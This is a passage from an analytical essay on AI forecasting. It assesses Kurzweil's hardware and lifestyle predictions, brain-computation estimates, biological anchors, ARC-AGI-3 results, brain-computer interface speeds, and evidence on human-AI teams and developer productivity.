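The uncertainty looks enormous in prices but is more manageable in dates. A price expected in 20 years could plausibly be reached at any time between year 14 and year 30. That range is still useful for planning, but it is much too wide to predict a particular year.

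By this standard, Kurzweil's forecast from 2005 was not unusually bad. His formula overestimated the growth of computing power per dollar up to 2023 by a factor of about twenty. Based on the figures for transistor prices, the 95 per cent range for an 18-year forecast extends to a factor of 29 in either direction. The comparison is rough, because computing power per dollar may vary more or less than transistor prices, but it suggests that his main mistake was to give dates without ranges.

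If shocks are permanent, as in a random walk, a trend that has fallen behind its forecast can't be expected to catch up, so the forecaster should start again from the latest measurement. Kurzweil has updated his growth rate but kept 2045 as his date for the singularity.

Two limits of Farmer and Lafond's study justify more caution than its results suggest. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Their results therefore show only how well trends continue in technologies already known to have improved. They also tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, half the time from 2005 to 2045. At the longer horizons within that limit, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

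### Kurzweil's hardware date

Kurzweil's curve predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, in about 2023. A graphics card is the cheapest common source of computing power, and Nvidia launched one at almost exactly the right price, the $999 GeForce RTX 5080, in January 2025. It has 10,752 cores. Each does two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition, and runs through 2.62 billion cycles a second:

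10,752 × 2 × 2.62 billion ≈ 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second

This is 1/178 of 10^16. The figure is for 32-bit numbers, the traditional precision for graphics. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, and the card has special circuits that process these faster.

| Numerical precision | Peak operations per second for $999 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 178-fold |
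| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44-fold |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 22-fold |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 11-fold |
| 4-bit, skipping half the values as zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | 6-fold |

The card falls short at every precision. The rates used here are the manufacturer's peak rates, which real programs seldom reach, and the price excludes the rest of the computer. However, Kurzweil measured in constant dollars. A thousand dollars in 2005 had the buying power of about $1,600 in 2025, so adjusting for inflation reduces each shortfall by almost two-fifths.

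The 4-bit figure is arguably the fairest to Kurzweil, because from 2000 onwards he counted the calculations of neural networks. An 11-fold shortfall is about 3.5 doublings. Without the adjustment for inflation, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2029 if each doubling took sixteen months and around 2032 if each took two years. At 32-bit precision, the dates would be 2035 and 2040. His hardware date therefore looks at least six years too early, and perhaps seventeen. Going from 32 bits to 4 made this card sixteen times as fast, but further gains from lower precision are limited because the number of bits can be halved only twice more before it reaches one.

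The gap arose largely because Kurzweil's yearly doubling required both the number of transistors and their speed to double every two years. The number kept growing, but the speed stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. In 2004 Intel was already selling a processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second, well above the rate of the 2025 graphics card. Ten more doublings of speed between 2005 and 2025 would have made chips about a thousand times as fast. By January 2025 Kurzweil's curve was at about 900 times the card's 32-bit performance, so the missing doublings are enough to account for the whole gap.

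Chip engineers were already discussing this problem when Kurzweil was writing. A forecaster who asked why chips were getting faster could have expected one of the two sources of growth to fail, but this could not be seen in the shape of the curve.

### Predictions drawn from the trends

Kurzweil also used his trends to predict what everyday life would be like. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues judged 42 per cent of his 1999 forecasts for 2009 to be true or weakly true. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, also made in 1999. The 34 assessors rated 24 per cent as true or weakly true (12 per cent each), 15 per cent as weakly false and 52 per cent as false, and couldn't decide about the rest.

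Other graders have been harsher. One found that 7 per cent of the predictions in a Wikipedia list were correct, although an admirer had cited the same list in support of an accuracy of 86 per cent. The results differ partly because some graders forgive more vagueness than others. The volunteers' judgement is probably the most useful, because many people graded independently and covered the statements systematically.

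Some of the predictions failed because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil expected, as the graphics card shows. In other cases he misread the trend from the start. He wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong post, accuses him of choosing examples that fit his law and leaving out the many technologies that don't.

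The same review criticises his "detailed storytelling", which probably explains more of the errors. The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements. They judged all five false, and most concerned virtual reality or lifelike telephone calls. One was that calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes. This would require the hardware to be cheap enough, the displays to be comfortable, telephone companies to support them and people to want to use them. A reliable trend in computing helps mainly with predicting the first of these conditions. If each condition independently had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 24 per cent.

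Remote meetings show that the hardware can be ready long before a prediction comes true. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019. Computers and networks could have supported this for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. The 2020 pandemic then moved offices and schools online within weeks, without any sudden advance in computing. The assessors gave their highest accuracy ratings to the statements that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue, neither of which depends much on exponential growth.

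If slower trends were the main problem, many of Kurzweil's false predictions for 2019 should come true later. Armstrong suggested grading them again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. By 2039, computing power per dollar will probably have passed the level he expected for 2019, so any predictions that are still false then will have failed for some other reason.

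## Whether computing power and test scores measure intelligence

A forecaster can predict a curve correctly and still be wrong about when machines will match people, because the curve may not measure intelligence. Kurzweil's dates depend on the assumption that a machine doing as much computing as a brain could be about as intelligent. Forecasters who extrapolate test scores must instead assume that a system with a high score also has abilities nobody tested.

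### How much computing a brain does

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which a computer could do with about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so his estimate for the whole brain was 10^14. Kurzweil used 10^16 for reproducing what each brain region does and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection.

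Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and he thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate used a similar number of connections but assumed 200 calculations per second for each, which explains much of the difference between the two estimates.

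Carlsmith thinks 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10 per cent. The retina illustrates why the range is so wide. It performs tasks Moravec did not account for, such as anticipating motion, and neural networks that predict its output use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing power as he estimated for it. Scaling up from those networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second for the whole brain.

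A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which moves a date by 4.4 years if computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, or by 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. The table starts with a $999 graphics card from January 2025, which performs 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

| Operations per second for one brain | Basis | $1,000 buys it (16-month doubling) | $1,000 buys it (two-year doubling) |
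|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec | before 2025 | before 2025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, function of each region | 2032 | 2036 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 2037 | 2043 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 2046 | 2056 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, probably more than needed | 2054 | 2069 |

These dates are for hardware only. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17 operations per second, 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

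Carlsmith also doubts that a single number is "equivalent" to a brain. He compares the problem to a river with one steel bridge. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks that bridge is equivalent to, but an engineer can ask how many bricks would be enough to build another one. Carlsmith's figures likewise estimate how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does, and a better design might need much less.

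### Biological anchors

Carlsmith wanted the figure for a different purpose than Kurzweil did. Developers need far more computing to train an AI system than to run it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself Go over about five million games. Because training also produces the software, estimating the computing it requires quantifies part of the problem that hardware forecasts leave out.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on this idea in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her anchors are amounts of computing suggested by biology. One is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which is 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years). Another, about 10^41 operations, is a rough total for all the nervous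 systems in the history of evolution.

Her estimates between these were for training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. They vary enormously with how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. If feedback takes a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computing. Cotra weighted each anchor, added forecasts of hardware prices, spending and training efficiency, and concluded that there was an even chance that someone could afford transformative AI by about 2050.

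Yudkowsky criticized the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the resources one uses are almost no guide to what the other needs. He also expected researchers to find better methods at dates nobody could predict, which would make any requirement based on current methods too high. If new methods can only lower the requirement, the report's estimate is still useful as a rough upper limit.

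Progress since 2020 supports Yudkowsky about methods. Cotra assumed that researchers would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold reduction every year. If transformative AI would have taken 10^35 operations to train with the methods of 2020, it would have needed about 300 billion times as much computing as OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations that year. If spending doubles every two years and computing per dollar every two and a half, close to Cotra's long-run assumptions, the computing in the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year. Developers would then close the gap around 2050 if the efficiency of their methods also doubles every two and a half years, or around 2035 if it triples every year.

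In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. The anchors are harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twenty times the figure for a human upbringing, yet its time horizon was only four minutes. A lifetime's worth of computing was clearly not enough with the methods of 2023. The higher anchors remain untested because nobody has trained a system with anything near that much computing.

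Cotra's approach has a clear advantage over Kurzweil's because, when its efficiency assumption turned out to be too low, anyone could replace that assumption and see how far the forecast date moved. Yudkowsky was right that the date would move, but his objection didn't include an estimate of how far.

### When linear growth is exponential

Even if researchers agreed on how much computing a human-level system needs, they still wouldn't know how much more intelligent a system with ten times as much would be. The answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. Walsh calls this a quibble and assumes for the rest of his argument that some reasonable scale exists. But the choice of scale matters a great deal to a forecaster who has to say what more computing will achieve.

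*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how computing power has improved performance in five fields. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power added a roughly constant amount to performance, so exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of the variation in performance that computing explains |
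|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Weather forecasting is the clearest example, because its errors can be measured in degrees, a familiar unit. The computing power of the American government's forecasters grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Their average error for three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, reducing the error to 2.0 degrees would take about a thousand times as much computing power, or some 18 years of growth at the past pace. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, the exponential growth Kurzweil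 describes would bring steady progress and no intelligence explosion.

Chess appears to show the same pattern, partly because of how the Elo rating system works. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A program given ten times the computing power gains 242 points, so its odds against the original version are about 4 to 1. With a hundred times the computing power, they are about 16 to 1. With each tenfold increase, progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and both descriptions are correct.

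Linear gains can also be decisive once they pass a threshold. A chess program rated 400 points below the world champion would score about 9 per cent against him, and one rated 400 points above him would score about 91 per cent. Chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year, so they took about 21 years to get from one level to the other. The chess master David Levy thought no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest human rating ever, which gives odds of about 46 to 1 in its favour.

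The ratings were rising all along, but anyone who watched only the championship would have seen decades without change and then a sudden defeat. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

Some of the gains that Thompson and colleagues attribute to computing probably came from better methods. Programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster, so the two effects are hard to separate. One study they cite found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues had data on only five systems.

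### Definitions of intelligence

Chess ratings measure one skill, and METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit. Neither is a measure of intelligence, and as Ord notes, researchers have no agreed one. The computer scientist François Chollet proposed a definition in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill is a poor guide, because developers can buy skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, its efficiency on a task is

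difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand, the one that needed ten hours is more intelligent.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities vary together among people. Each of ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision, counts for 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

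GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Its total depends on how the scores are combined. The ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the scores together, including the zero for memory. Which total better describes a system that can't remember yesterday's work may depend on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a disabling weakness. They also note that developers partly compensate for poor memory by letting models read very long records of what has happened so far.

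One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI differently, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It judges that Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets this standard but has abilities too uneven to qualify. A system that knows a great deal but learns slowly could meet this definition and still fail Chollet's.

### The ARC tests

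Chollet designed a series of tests around his definition. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the test resisted most AI approaches for five years. After OpenAI's o3 model did well on it, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version in March 2025. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 per cent on both versions.

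The foundation wanted the third version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and expected it to require new capabilities. This version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games with no instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the test, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

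The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level of a game:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score can't exceed 100 per cent. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score.

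When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the game.

| Model and date | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
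| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's settings | Semi-private | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. For Astra, these settings mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these settings and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the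 standard software.

Which score is fair depends on what the test is for. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rejects software built for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible because people keep their memories between moves, so a model that loses its reasoning is at a disadvantage, while custom software can supply intelligence that belongs to its programmers. With a hand-built strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the programmers knew and zero on one they didn't. Some cases are less clear. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. They reported 99 per cent on the public games without changing the models.

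Scores in the standard set-up are the best measure of progress, and the top score there rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later score of 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These results count against the expectation that such tests would stay hard for AI systems for long. The foundation had thought that even systems able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A cruder forecast from July was more accurate. Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would bring near-perfect scores by the end of the year.

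Someone who thought scaling alone would fail can still argue that developers supplied the missing capability, such as better working memory. The results don't separate the effects of more computing power from those of new training methods. But the argument is of little use for predicting dates if developers can supply what is missing within six months.

The results don't justify equating the score with general intelligence either. The test counts only the actions a system takes after a game begins, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the system's prior knowledge and experience. A model may have practised on a vast number of similar problems in training. People bring years of experience too, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale. The comparison between people and models also depends on whether one counts actions or money. The foundation paid its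 testers about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, which is $139 per game if it played all 135 and more if it played fewer.

The human standard of "100 per cent" is less demanding than it sounds. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize now describes it as the median among players who finished the level. Because the formula squares any shortfall, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games. Astra may therefore have outperformed a typical person even in the standard set-up.

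In April, Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is now planning a fourth test, about inventing new ideas. Because each new test targets what AI still can't do, the series is useful for finding weaknesses, but scores from different tests can't be joined into one curve of rising intelligence.

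Among people, a high score on unfamiliar puzzles is some evidence of other abilities, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists found this pattern in people, and it need not hold for AI systems, whose developers can train one ability without the rest. METR's November results suggest that the pattern is weak in AI systems, since leading models still could not design useful tests for METR's researchers two months after Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3.

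## Whether people and machines together keep pace

In late 2026, leading models were still poor at designing useful tests, so people could improve on what machines did alone. Those who expect people and machines to advance as one system think this will continue. That can happen only if the link between them is fast enough and people keep adding something as the machines improve.

### A forecast for brain-computer interfaces

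A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons and turns them into text or commands. Kurzweil's merger of minds and machines would need a very fast one. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) used these devices as an example of careless extrapolation. He reported that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts argued that at this rate of progress, the link would be as fast as speech by 2020.

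The two measurements actually imply a much earlier date. A 20-fold rise in four years is 4.3 doublings, or one every 11 months. Five letters make about one word, so the speed in 2006 was one word a minute, and steady doubling gives

words a minute = 20^((year − 2006)/4)

This reaches 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, in about 2013. Reaching that speed in 2020 would require a doubling time of 23 months, close to the two years of Moore's law, so the enthusiasts may have borrowed their growth rate from computer chips.

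That would fit Nordmann's main objection, that they had no grounds for applying Moore's law to biology and the study of the mind. He pointed out that Moore's law had succeeded partly because chip-makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. He also thought the forecast ignored how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit, which made the process far more tedious than talking. Making it easier would require knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

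Later results show how far off the forecast was. The table's 2021 figures come from Physics World and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and its 2023 figures come from a review of implant trials, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The 2026 figures come from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), Neuralink's own figure as reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and a study of home use, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026).

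| Year | What the user attempts or imagines | Measured words a minute | Steady doubling from 2002 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nordmann's figure | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | Speech | 15 | 76,000 |
| 2021 | Handwriting | 18 | 76,000 |
| 2023 | Speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 340,000 |
| 2023 | Speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 340,000 |
| 2026 | Typing, top speed | 22 | 3.2 million |
| 2026 | Finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.2 million |
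| 2026 | Speech at home, average | 56 | 3.2 million |

The rise from 1 word a minute to 62 in 17 years is still impressive. It amounts to about six doublings, or one every 2.9 years. Much of the gain came in a single step, when researchers switched from having people select letters to decoding their attempts to speak. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of paradigms, but the new method can't produce words faster than the user can attempt to say them, and natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

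Speed has not risen since 2023, but accuracy and convenience have improved a lot. The speech implant of 2021 got three quarters of the words right. Card and colleagues implanted 256 electrodes in a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The latest version of their decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right when he copied sentences from a screen. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

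Nordmann was right that effort would limit speed. The man's results got worse when he was tired. He later stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face as if speaking. He found this easier, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* describes how researchers at Stanford are trying to reduce the effort further by decoding sentences that people only imagine saying.

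Engineers made these gains without the knowledge of thoughts that Nordmann expected them to need. They recorded the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles and trained a program to match its signals to sounds. As with language models, training made a theory unnecessary. But this method works because speech has a known set of sounds for the program to learn. Nobody has a comparable list for memories or ideas, so Nordmann may still be right about a direct link to thought.

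### Restoring abilities and adding to them

Implants also let people move a cursor. The best of three volunteers in a 2017 study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, claimed a record of 11.32 bits a second. The company also claims to have outperformed most able-bodied people, but nobody has independently checked this, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

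If the two figures are comparable, speed tripled in nine years, doubling every five and a half years. Musk had predicted that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude". *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) gives the previous best as 10.39 bits a second, which the new record beat by 9 per cent.

This rate is a huge gain for someone who is paralysed but would be a small one for a healthy person, because people using an ordinary mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second. It is only about a ninth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge considered a modest link, useful mainly to stroke patients.

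Trials of brain implants are still small and medical. Neuralink has implanted its device in just over 30 people. In November 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices well enough to live more independently, and whether the implant is safe and reliable over the long term. In March 2026, Chinese regulators approved a commercial implant for people with spinal cord injuries, according to the website Live in the Future.

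Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies for people with paralysis or severe speech problems and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. None of these is designed to improve the thinking of healthy people, and no company or laboratory appears to have shown that an implant can do so. Healthy people can already talk to a computer faster than any of these devices can decode speech. An implant would have to do something different to help them, such as put information into memory. The speeds in the table don't indicate when that will be possible, so they offer little support for Kurzweil's forecast that people will connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

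### Do teams beat the better partner?

People can work closely with machines without implants, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on teams that communicate through a screen. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered analysis that combines the results of 106 of these experiments to compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

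The measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

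A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Suppose each case has two possible diagnoses, and that out of 100 patients, an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly and a doctor working alone diagnoses 75 correctly. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and overrules 20 of them, correcting 6 of its 10 mistakes but also rejecting 14 correct answers. Together they get 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 right, which is 7 more than the doctor alone but 8 fewer than the AI alone.

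A person who can overrule an AI improves the results only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, overruling two correct answers would leave the team worse off than the AI alone, even if she also caught its one mistake. Consistent with this reasoning, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gained from working together when the person was the better partner and lost when the AI was.

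Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the old and new estimates overlap, so they don't show that teams have fallen further behind.

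Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, and results varied enormously between experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves. Comparing teams with the better of two measured scores is also slightly unfair to the teams, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Still, two largely separate sets of studies reached the same result, which is good evidence that a person and an AI system working together don't normally do better than both would alone.

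Teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports Engelbart's view that the method matters as much as the tool. However, Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess provides the longest record of how a partnership between people and machines changes as the machines improve. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, finishing ahead of Hydra, a specialised chess machine, and grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing the programs.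 They knew how to make the programs examine a position more deeply and which one to trust when the programs disagreed.

So people could still add something at least eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion. This is strong evidence for the distinction Lenoir's account suggested between a machine surpassing a person and a machine surpassing a person who can use it.

In chess, a person working with a program now seems to have little or no advantage over the program alone. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above any human, so people have little chance of recognising the programs' rare mistakes. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, top-level games almost always end in draws. If human judgement still mattered much, the players with the best judgement should win more often.

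Draws are weaker evidence than defeats would be, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and once programs come close to it, no human partner can improve the result. Scientific research has no known limit of this kind, so people could remain useful there for longer. But chess shows that a team of people and machines can have a real advantage for years and then lose it.

### Software developers

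Programming is a better guide to research than chess, and developers have adopted AI faster than most professions. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. As the programmer Willison noted on his weblog, they believed it had made them faster, and they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

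METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimated that those ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and that the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

Improvements in AI had made the experiment harder to run. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026 and that its figures are likely to understate the effect, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

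Surveys give larger numbers. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI roughly tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when the first trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The surveys should therefore carry less weight than measurements of work.

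The best such measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone normally checks before they are added. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes among colleagues.

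Output slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, and the main estimate links AI to output 1.46 times as high. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, then kept growing over many months. This suggests that short trials may miss much of the benefit, as Engelbart would have expected if people need time to change how they work.

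The developers didn't achieve this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also worked only about one extra day a month. But they chose for themselves when to adopt AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain, and other methods give estimates from 14 to 42 per cent. The company also gave them unlimited access to AI tools, and the gains were small and uncertain in its older code. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as closer to an upper limit than an average. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software.

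### When review became the limit

The company soon had more code than people could check. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The share that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers also looked less closely, with the share of pull requests given a written human comment falling from 39 to 21 per cent.

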